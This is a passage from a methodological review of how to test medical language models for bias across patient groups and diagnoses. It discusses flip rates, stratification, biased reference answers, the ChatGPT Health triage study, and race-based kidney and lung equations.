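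Before the test, Young and Matthews decided to treat flip rates below 5% as random variation. To check this limit, they sent 500 cases twice to one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and only 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed (0.4%). But they ran this check on a different company's servers than the main test and did not repeat it on the other four models.

The study's "blind" condition provides a rough check on all five. The researchers deleted the line with the patient's name, age and sex, and replaced pronouns such as "she" with "they". Judging by the paper's example, this makes the man's and woman's prompts identical. Unless a gendered word survived elsewhere in a prompt, any remaining flips must come from the model's own instability. The paper does not use the condition this way, but doing so changes how its results look.

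| Model | Flip rate, name and sex swapped | Flip rate, blind | Flips rating the woman less urgent, per 100 rating the man less urgent (name and sex swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 134 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 215 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 92 |

For Mistral and Nemotron, the flip rate after the swap is lower than the rate for apparently identical prompts, and for DeepSeek the two rates are almost equal. These three models' flip rates are therefore not evidence that they respond to the patient's sex, although Young and Matthews conclude that all five models do. The blind rate is an imperfect baseline, because removing a patient's age may make a model less sure of its answer. This could be why Nemotron was even less stable on the blind prompts.

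The direction of the flips is better evidence. Random flips should go against women and men equally often, and DeepSeek's were almost exactly balanced in the blind condition. With names and sexes in the prompt, they went against women more than twice as often as against men (confidence interval 190 to 244 flips against women per 100 against men). The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated only the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and only the man in 10. Gemini's flips also went against women more often, but the imbalance was smaller.

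Young and Matthews also changed the name and the sex separately. Replacing the patient's name with another of the same sex changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, in no consistent direction. Replacing only the words for the patient's sex changed 11.0%, with 157 changes against women for every 100 against men. The stated sex therefore seems to account for at least part of DeepSeek's bias.

### Homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use

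Jarrett and colleagues (2026) linked their audit of emergency triage to patients' outcomes. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they found harmful changes in priority when a record mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits, and when the patient's age was changed. They found none for race, language or insurance.

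Unlike a flip rate, patient outcomes can show whether a change in priority was a mistake. If a model lowers a patient's priority after reading about a psychiatric illness, and the records show that the patient later needed intensive care, the lower priority was probably wrong.

The audit of children's triage by Aljohani and colleagues also used real emergency records, and its results depend on which versions of a record are compared. When they added a line about active or past substance use, Qwen2.5-7B rated the case as less urgent in 19.9% of cases and more urgent in 6.5%, a net 13 points toward less urgent. But a line saying that the patient did not use drugs also lowered the urgency, by a net 9 points, so the difference between the two versions is only about 5 points. After the model was trained further on triage cases, the line about substance use raised the urgency more often (5.1% of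 cases) than it lowered it (2.6%).

In the same audit, homelessness made Qwen2.5-7B rate children as more urgent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Jarrett and colleagues' finding of harm, because moving one patient up a queue can delay someone who is sicker.

### The clinician's choice of words

Changing "Black" to "White" in a real note leaves the clinician's other words unchanged. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those other words affect treatment. It used cases written for the study rather than real records, to control exactly what changed. The four cases involved sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm.

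The researchers replaced up to 21 neutral phrases in each case with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" They also varied the patients' names, ages, sexes and, except in the sickle cell case, races. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose among four treatments for each patient.

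All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment when the case contained stigmatising language. A single sentence of it produced a significant shift, and more sentences produced a larger one. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and the fibromyalgia case was the most affected. The patient's demographic details had much smaller effects than the wording.

Making the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Asking a model to rewrite the case in neutral language before choosing a treatment worked less well.

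Some of the replacements change medical information as well as tone. In one version, the patient is called "narcotic dependent", while in the neutral version he usually needs opioids for his eight to ten pain crises a year. Less intensive treatment is also not always worse. In the sickle cell case, the highest score went to 4 mg of hydromorphone, four times the dose that Q-Pain counts as high. Huang and colleagues did not compare the stigmatising phrases with harmless rewordings of similar length, but if the models were only sensitive to rewording in general, all nine would be unlikely to shift in the same direction.

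Clinicians do write this way in real notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* uses 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, and annotators had labelled 3,249 of them (64%) as stigmatising. The researchers who built the collection looked for words such as "noncompliant", so the percentage does not apply to all sentences in the notes.

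Huang and colleagues list "demanding" as a typical stigmatising word, and Adam and colleagues had found it associated with Black patients in nurses' notes from New York. If clinicians describe Black patients more harshly, a model could recommend less treatment for them without responding to race. Editing the race label would not reveal this, because both versions of the note would contain the same harsh words.

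### Comparing groups of different patients

Comparing real Black and White patients using their unedited notes would include the effect of such wording, along with every other difference between the groups. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The models read MIMIC-IV notes and predicted whether each patient would die within a year or return to hospital within 90 days.

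The models generally predicted worse outcomes for African American patients than for White patients, and the differences by race were larger than those by sex. Stating the patient's demographic details in the prompt mostly narrowed the racial gap in GPT-4's predictions, but not in the other models'. The readmission results are hard to interpret because many of the predictions were barely better than guessing.

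The mortality test was also small, with 500 patients. In the example described earlier, the model correctly predicted survival 3.5 percentage points less often for African American patients than for White patients. About half of each group survived, so even if the patients had been split evenly between these two groups, each would have had only about 125 survivors. The margin of error would then be roughly 10 points, so the 3.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

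Researchers sometimes have to compare different patients because editing a trait would contradict the rest of the record, such as changing a 15-year-old into a baby when the note mentions school or a sports injury. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* instead compared pairs of real children, using notes from their emergency visits. In pairs of an infant and an adolescent, the model correctly identified the more urgent case nearly 90% of the time when it was the infant, but only about half the time when it was the adolescent.

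This suggests that the model tends to put younger children first. But infants and adolescents come to hospital with different illnesses, and serious illness may be easier to recognise in the infants' notes.

### When the groups have different illnesses

The first section's point about easy and hard cases also applies to patients' complaints. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients with chest pain and 60% of patients with abdominal pain, regardless of group. Suppose also that most of group A's patients have chest pain and most of group B's have abdominal pain.

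| | Accuracy in both groups | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Abdominal pain | 60% | 20% | 80% |

The overall accuracy for each group is

A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of complaints. A tester can find this by stratifying, which means comparing the groups within each complaint. Here the gap is zero within both complaints.

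The overall gap still matters to patients, because the model gives wrong answers to 34% of group B and 16% of group A. But stratifying shows that the hospital should improve the model's answers about abdominal pain or stop using the model for that complaint, and that removing patients' race from the prompt would not help.

To get a single figure for each group, a tester can give both groups the same mix of complaints:

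adjusted accuracy for a group = Σ (chosen share of each complaint × the group's accuracy on that complaint)

If half of each group's patients had chest pain and half had abdominal pain, both groups would score 75%. But when the model's accuracy on the same complaint differs between groups, the gap depends on the chosen mix. Suppose the model is right about only 50% of group B's patients with abdominal pain, and everything else stays the same. With group A's mix, the adjusted scores are 84% and 82%, a gap of 2 points. With group B's mix, they are 66% and 58%, a gap of 8 points. Both gaps are correct, but each applies to a different mix of complaints, so a tester should also report the results for each complaint.

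### What stratifying cannot repair

Patients with the same complaint may have different illnesses. Abdominal pain, for example, can mean indigestion or a burst appendix. If one group has more of the harder cases, a gap will remain that has nothing to do with the group itself. Zhou and colleagues balanced their sample so that the groups had the same death rate, but patients in different groups could still have been dying of different diseases.

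Finer categories make the comparison fairer, but they soon lead to the problem of small samples described earlier. Dividing 500 patients evenly between two groups and the eight types of complaint that Young and Matthews used would leave only about 31 patients for each combination of group and complaint.

Stratifying by the wrong variable can even create a difference between groups. Suppose nurses tend to judge group B's patients as less urgent than they are. A tester who compares only patients at triage level 3 will then be comparing sicker patients from group B with healthier ones from group A. The tester can't detect this from the numbers alone and has to know how the nurses assigned the levels. This is one reason Pfohl and colleagues want testers to state their assumptions about what causes what.

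Race data in health records can also be wrong or missing. Suppose a model is right for 80% of White patients and 70% of Black patients, but 10% of the patients recorded in each group belong to the other. The model's measured accuracy would be 79% and 71%, so the gap would appear to be 8 points instead of 10. This assumes that recording errors are unrelated to how difficult the cases are.

Patients whose race is missing may differ from the rest, so leaving them out can also distort a comparison. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language* reports that, on its measure of urgent evaluation in one emergency department, the rate was 11.2% for White patients, 7.3% for Black patients, and 19.1% for those recorded as "other", "unknown" or "not specified". Staff may not have had time to ask some of the sickest patients about their race. In the MIMIC-IV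 emergency data that Young and Matthews used, race was unknown for 2.2% of 407,428 visits, or about 9,000.

Uneven documentation causes a similar problem. If clinicians write less about one group's patients, a model has less information about them and will probably be less accurate for them. Comparing only notes of the same length doesn't solve this, because clinicians also write more about sicker patients. Dropping incomplete records doesn't either, because it may remove the patients for whom the model would do worst.

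Some patients hardly appear in the data. Young and Matthews excluded 6,155 visits in which the patient left before being seen, because those visits had no triage assessment. If long waits or dismissive staff drive away more patients from one group, a test on the remaining records can't show how the model would have treated those who left.

### When the recorded answer reflects unequal care

Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if the reference answers are biased. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff gave the wrong triage level to about a third of the most urgent patients. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to receive a level that was not urgent enough.

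Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need urgent care, and nurses recognise 90 in group A but only 70 in group B. A model that copies the nurses' decisions will always match the record, so it will appear equally accurate for both groups. A model that correctly identifies all 200 patients will seem to make 10 mistakes in group A and 30 in group B. The test would favour the model that repeats the nurses' bias. Stratifying by complaint wouldn't help, because the nurses' errors would still be in the record for every complaint.

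Poor reference answers do not always produce a false gap between groups. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* classified the triage levels nurses assigned in 74,564 visits by children with mental or behavioural problems. It found that 34.4% were appropriate, 57.1% were too urgent and 8.5% were not urgent enough. If a tester used the nurses' levels as reference answers, a model that always chose an appropriate level would be marked right only about a third of the time. But it would score almost the same for Black children (34%) as for White children (35%), because the nurses' errors were about equally common in both groups.

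Costs are a particularly risky reference answer. Young and Matthews cite a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that affected millions of US patients. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Yang and colleagues' cost projections have the same ambiguity, because a model could match hospital bills perfectly and still be a poor guide to who needs treatment.

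Hospital readmission also partly measures access to care, because a sick patient who can't get back to hospital counts as not readmitted. Death is harder to misrecord, but it too depends on treatment. If good care saves a patient the model rated as high-risk, the test counts the prediction as wrong.

Comparing outcomes can also miss a bias that editing the records would detect. Young and Matthews checked how often patients at each predicted triage level were later admitted or transferred, or died. Among those DeepSeek placed at level 2, the figures were 58% for women and 57% for men, and at level 3 they were 43% for both. By this measure, DeepSeek treated the sexes almost equally, but in pairs with the same symptoms and vital signs, it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. The net effect was about four patients in every hundred, too few to change the average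 outcome at each level much.

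## Are models equally good across symptoms and diagnoses?

A model that is less accurate on one complaint gives worse answers to groups in which that complaint is more common, so testers need to know how accuracy varies between illnesses. The most prominent recent evidence comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public, including how soon to see a clinician.

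### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined two races, two sexes, whether someone else made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. This produced 960 answers, each in a new conversation.

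The prompt template, printed in the study's supplement, is written in the patient's voice. One line reads "I'm a [AGE]-year-old [Black (if assigned)] [man/woman]", and other slots hold the symptoms, history and any test results. The chatbot must use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It must choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

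Three of the researchers, all physicians, set the reference answers. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the other half, which had one correct level.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
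| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. At level A, it was right in 65.6% of answers when the message included test results and 4.7% when it didn't. In one level A scenario, a mild sore throat, the chatbot always advised staying at home when the message included a negative strep test. Without the test result, it told the patient to see a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 answers, often to check for strep. The reference answer was "monitor at home" in both versions, although the negative test is a good part of the reason for staying at home.

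### Two scenarios behind the 52%

In the result that drew the most attention, 33 of 64 emergency answers (51.6%) sent the patient to a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of to the emergency department. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. But those 64 answers covered only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers later added four textbook emergencies.

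| Scenario | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The rate is 17% across all six scenarios and 3% without the asthma attack. None of these figures estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from the emergencies users bring to it. They also ran the four textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the system in between.

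The asthma patient is 36 and has wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. (The inhaler gave partial relief according to the supplement, but none according to a table in the paper.) In the fuller version, his oxygen is slightly low and his carbon dioxide slightly high, which can mean his breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health's answers often mentioned this, but then reassured the patient because he could still speak in full sentences.

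Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing. This is plausible, but two scenarios aren't enough to establish it. They also suggest that very urgent and very mild cases may be under-represented in the training data. Rarity among patients can't be the whole explanation, since asthma attacks are far more common than torn aortas.

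The supplement's results by specialty have the same weakness. Accuracy was 12.5% in lung medicine, 3.1% in gastroenterology and 100% in endocrinology, but each figure comes from one scenario in two versions. The lung scenario is the asthma attack again. The gastroenterology scenario is a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding who can stay at home, and the endocrinology scenario is a mild thyroid problem that needs a doctor within weeks. The scenarios therefore differ in urgency as well as specialty, and urgency alone could explain the gap in accuracy. The researchers warn against drawing inferences from this table.

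### Race, sex and a friend's opinion

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared groups using the 224 answers about patients who clearly needed level C or D. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and other patients in 16 of 112. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The counts and the odds ratio happened to be the same for women compared with men.

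Neither difference is significant, but that doesn't show that the groups were treated equally. The interval for race is compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage. Their under-triage rate could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. The abstract acknowledges this uncertainty, but the discussion credits ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

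The scenarios also left little room for a difference between groups, because the chatbot got the asthma attack wrong for nearly everyone and most of the other cases right for nearly everyone. Results were mixed only for ketoacidosis with test results, where it under-triaged Black patients in four of eight answers and the other patients in one of eight. This case accounts for the whole gap of three answers, because the remaining 30 errors were split evenly. It is weak evidence of bias, because even if the 16 answers were independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven about 28% of the time.

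The template stated race only for Black patients. Tonneau and colleagues found that models differ in whether they assume a person is White when race isn't stated, so the test may not have compared Black patients with White patients.

The misleading remarks had a clearer effect. In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the recommendation differed from the reference condition in 3.3% of answers without a remark and 13.3% with one. The odds ratio for a given vignette was 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), though the raw percentages give only about 4.5. According to the methods, some remarks played symptoms down and others raised a false alarm, but the abstract attributes the effect to friends or relatives who played symptoms down. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent, and nearly all those made after a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The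 test therefore shows that other people's opinions can sway the chatbot in borderline cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reassurance.

### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews and replies that *Nature Medicine* published, one reviewer objected that real users write long, disorganised messages, and that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that they needed a fixed text to isolate the effect of each change. They also argued that less complete messages would probably produce more errors, so their figures were likely to be a lower bound.

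Another reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write, and suspected that forcing the chatbot to choose a letter hid more cautious advice. The researchers had not tried any other wording, and they added the forced choice to their list of limitations. The reviewer also asked about the small number of emergencies, which led the researchers to test the four textbook cases. After seeing those results, the reviewer concluded that the chatbot seemed to handle emergencies better than the researchers had first suggested. The reviewer also raised the problem of clustered answers, noting that 960 answers were not 960 separate tests if the 16 conditions barely changed the answer. In the published paper, the researchers acknowledge that most of the errors came from asthma, but they still report the 52% figure in the abstract.

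The same reviewer asked for more cases on suicide, because a banner offering a crisis line had appeared in all 16 answers to one vignette and in none when the message also included normal test results. When the researchers tested seven scenarios, the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes, which is a serious inconsistency. They also claimed that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, but this has less support. By the supplement's classification, it appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who mentioned a method (17%) and 25 of 128 answers to those who didn't (20%).

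According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

### Re-tests with newer models and free text

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 60 vignettes. They used only the reference condition, which has no remarks or obstacles. They also had a model rewrite each vignette as a patient's message with the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two judging models assigned a letter to each free-text answer.

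| Message | Answer | Within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answering instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely depended on the format, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled between the first and third rows. Whenever the models had to give a letter, the only emergency they missed was the asthma attack without test results. In free text, they typically told that patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges scored this advice as C. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something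 the patient still had to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up.

The physician who audited the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly belonged in an emergency department. If that is right, much of the original 52% reflects a disputed reference answer. But this physician was also an author, and three other physicians had agreed on the reference answer based on guidelines.

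In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that natural messages make models better at triage. They based this claim on 17 scenarios written by models. On one of them, also an asthma attack, three models recommended emergency care in 0–24% of answers when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could write freely. On the original vignettes the effect was reversed, and the researchers withdrew the general claim. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026), a related study of smaller open models, found that multiple choice helped some models and hurt another.

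The re-test did not include ChatGPT Health, so these results do not show that it is safe. The original data show one under-triaged answer on the four emergency vignettes in the reference condition, which is too few to compare with the newer models' 16.7%.

### Four diagnoses in real records

Comparing diagnoses properly takes many patients with each. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used 2,400 patients from MIMIC-IV who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain. According to *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which reused the data, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

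The models were Llama 2 and its derivatives, which are long out of date. Each model read the patient's history and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans before naming a diagnosis. The three models that could do this identified 75–82% of appendicitis cases but averaged only 46–55% across the four diagnoses. One reason is that 83% of the radiology reports for appendicitis directly described a swollen or fluid-filled appendix. Doctors also found appendicitis easy. In a comparison on 80 patients, with all the information provided, three of four doctors correctly diagnosed all 20 appendicitis patients.

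Strict marking affected the ranking too. The medical model Meditron failed on cholecystitis mostly because it answered "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation.

Later studies have used the same patients but changed the task. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) kept the step-by-step requests and removed any field that could reveal the diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) had Llama 3 8B, a small older model, choose among the four diagnoses. The table shows how often the model was right for patients with each diagnosis.

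| Information and training | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only, no extra training | 47.9% | 34.6% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| All information, no extra training | 73.9% | 70.0% | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| All information, after training on such records | 97.9% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 90.7% |

Pancreatitis is the easiest diagnosis in the first two rows, and appendicitis is the easiest in the third. So a statement such as "the model is weak on appendicitis" is true only for a particular amount of information and training.

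These figures can also mislead because the model had only four options. A model that answers "pancreatitis" whenever it is unsure will correctly diagnose most pancreatitis patients, but it will also give that diagnosis to many patients with something else. A model that always answered "appendicitis" would be right for every appendicitis patient and for 40% of all 2,400 patients. Testers should therefore also report how often each diagnosis was correct when the model gave it.

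### Current models by urgency and specialty

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer chatbots in July 2026 with 150 questions about lung and breathing problems. Two respiratory physicians graded the free-text answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
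|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable answers, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable answers, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Under-triaged, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |

Each risk level had 50 questions, so this is much better evidence that current models do worse on urgent cases than two scenarios could provide. These models did best on the mildest cases, unlike ChatGPT Health in January. The grading may explain part of the decline at higher risk levels, since an acceptable answer to a high-risk question had to mention every essential warning sign.

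The results by disease are less informative. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 18 of 20 questions about asthma, 17 of 20 about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 19 of 20 about chronic cough. One question equals five percentage points, so these scores are too close to show a difference between the diseases. The model did worst on acute symptoms and emergencies (23 of 30), probably because they are urgent.

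Comparing specialties across separate studies is even harder. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, under-triage ranged from 10% to 22% between models, compared with 5% to 13% across all the respiratory questions. But the two studies used different questions, and definitions of under-triage vary. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests that the lowest rate may reflect a stricter definition that counted only errors likely to cause harm. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* found that models did at least as well on difficult published cases outside gastroenterology as on those within it. This gives no sign of a general weakness in other specialties.

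### How many cases each diagnosis needs

Two diagnoses can't form a counterfactual pair, because the patients' symptoms have to differ. The tester must compare separate sets of cases, and the number needed for each diagnosis is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's true accuracy on the two diagnoses, again for 80% power at the 5% threshold.

| Accuracy on the two diagnoses | Distinct cases needed for each |
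|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 |

A test with 20 cases per diagnosis can reliably detect only gaps of nearly 40 percentage points or more. Comparing many diagnoses at once takes even more cases, and running each case under 16 conditions doesn't make up for having too few. A disease that affects one patient in a thousand would appear only two or three times in 2,400 unselected records, so testers have to search for cases of rare diseases or write them.

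Even with enough cases, those for one diagnosis may be harder than those for another. *ClinBench-HPB* (2025), a test on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, shows that which cases look harder can depend on the scoring. When scored by patient, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 50% on patients from journals and 13.5% on patients from a hospital. When scored by disease, it got 60% on the journal patients and 71% on the hospital patients. The score per patient seems to require finding all of a patient's diseases, and the hospital patients had about eight each, while the journal patients had one or two.

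One remedy is to give doctors the same cases. Suppose a model is right about 95% of appendicitis patients and 80% of diverticulitis patients, and doctors with the same information are right about 98% and 83%. The model's 15-point gap between the diagnoses then mostly reflects how hard the cases are, since it is three points behind the doctors on both. Testers can also account for difficulty when choosing cases by including mild, typical and unusual examples of every diagnosis, with the same kinds of test results. To compare specialties, they need cases at every level of urgency in each specialty.

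The same applies to a suspected bias within one diagnosis. Testing whether ChatGPT Health under-triages Black patients with ketoacidosis would require many different ketoacidosis cases, each with the race stated in both versions, but the original study had one. If the answer changed between versions in 15% of the pairs, detecting a ten-point difference would take about 120 cases.

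## When should the answer differ between groups?

A patient's age, sex or race can change the right answer to a medical question, change only how likely a disease is, or make no difference.

| What the trait changes | Example | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | A fever of 38.5 °C in a three-week-old baby or an eight-year-old | Sends the baby to hospital at once, but may advise care at home for the older child |
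| Only the likelihood of a disease | A breast lump in a woman or a man | Considers cancer in both, although it is far more common in women |
| Nothing | A broken wrist in a Black or a White patient | Recommends the same pain relief |

A trait can matter for one question and not for another. A patient's sex affects the likely causes of lower abdominal pain but is irrelevant to pain relief for a broken wrist. Testers therefore have to judge each combination of trait and question separately.

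### When identical answers are wrong

Suppose a tester writes 100 counterfactual pairs about 30-year-olds, each with a man and a woman, and asks whether each patient needs a pregnancy test. In 20 pairs the complaint is lower abdominal pain, and only the women in those 20 pairs need the test.

| Model | Patients it would test | Flip rate | Wrong answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The 20 women with lower abdominal pain | 20% | 0 |
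| B | Nobody | 0% | 20 |
| C | All 40 patients with lower abdominal pain, including the men | 0% | 20 |

A tester who looked only at the flip rate would rank the one correct model last. Model B would pass, although it would miss pregnancies outside the womb, which can be fatal. Measuring the instability floor and the paraphrase baseline would not help, because they show whether a model responds to the patient's sex, not whether it should. *Compared to What?* acknowledges this limit of its method. The tester can solve this by writing a separate reference answer for each version of the case and counting errors instead of flips.

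### Race in kidney and lung equations

It is harder to say when race should matter, because doctors have often treated racial differences as biological on weak evidence. Critics call this race-based medicine, and the best-known example is the estimate of kidney function. Doctors calculate it from creatinine, a waste product from muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the first widely used equation, published in 1999, included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim the paper calls a misconception. In the 2009 version, the adjustment was

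estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for any other patient with the same creatinine, age and sex

If a patient's kidney function estimate is 55 without the adjustment for race, it becomes 64 with the adjustment for a Black patient. Doctors use 60 as a threshold for chronic kidney disease, so the adjustment could make a Black patient seem healthy and delay a referral to a specialist.

US kidney societies dropped race from the equation for estimating kidney function in 2021. AJMC's *Dual Biomarker Approach Best for Equitable Kidney Disease Risk Assessment* reports that the gap in five-year risk of kidney failure between Black and other patients was 1.4 percentage points with the race-adjusted estimate and 0.37 points with the estimate that leaves race out. A given result from the new equation therefore seems to indicate a more similar risk in both groups.

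Williams (2025) disagrees in *Comment on “Kidney Function and Incident Stroke and Dementia”* and argues that the old equation was better. Black patients whom the new equation moved from above 60 to below it developed dementia at a rate of 11.4 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 5.6 for patients above 60 on both equations and 23.3 for those below 60 on both. In Williams's view, the reclassified patients resemble the healthier group. But these patients are close to the threshold, so they should be healthier than most people below it whichever equation is right. Dementia is also only an indirect sign of kidney disease.

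Leaving race out also requires assumptions. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) examines the reference values doctors use to judge whether a patient's lung function is normal. Separate values for Black patients count their lower average lung function as healthy, even if pollution or dangerous work caused it. The newer values average across races. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that this is equivalent to assuming that harmful exposures cause 62% of the lung function gap between Black and White Americans, and nobody knows whether that figure is right.

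By May 2026, medical societies had also removed race from calculators for heart disease risk and for vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by weak bones, because removing it would have reduced accuracy disproportionately for underserved groups.

### Do models repeat discarded claims?

Language models learned from text written when doctors still used the old equations. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions, each asked five times. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race and found some from all four models.

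All four models gave answers that wrongly described differences in thickness between Black and White skin, but correctly said that brain size doesn't differ by race. GPT-4 answered the question about pain thresholds correctly in all five runs, while Claude's answers sometimes included a biological difference. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes used race to calculate kidney function even when the question didn't mention race. The models adjusted lung capacity for race only when the question mentioned a Black patient.

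Some of these errors, such as the claim about skin thickness, were old myths, but others were outdated advice. Lung societies had recommended race-specific values since 2005, and researchers developed the race-averaged ones only in 2022.

Pfohl and colleagues later put the same nine questions to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Its answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race contained no inappropriate claims, but some of the other problems remained.

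Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the kidney adjustment in three models. They invented 20,000 patients, half of them Black and half White, and asked each model to estimate the patients' kidney function from age, sex, race and creatinine. They then fitted the old equation's formula to the answers to find how much each model multiplied the estimate for a Black patient.

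| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 equation | None | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

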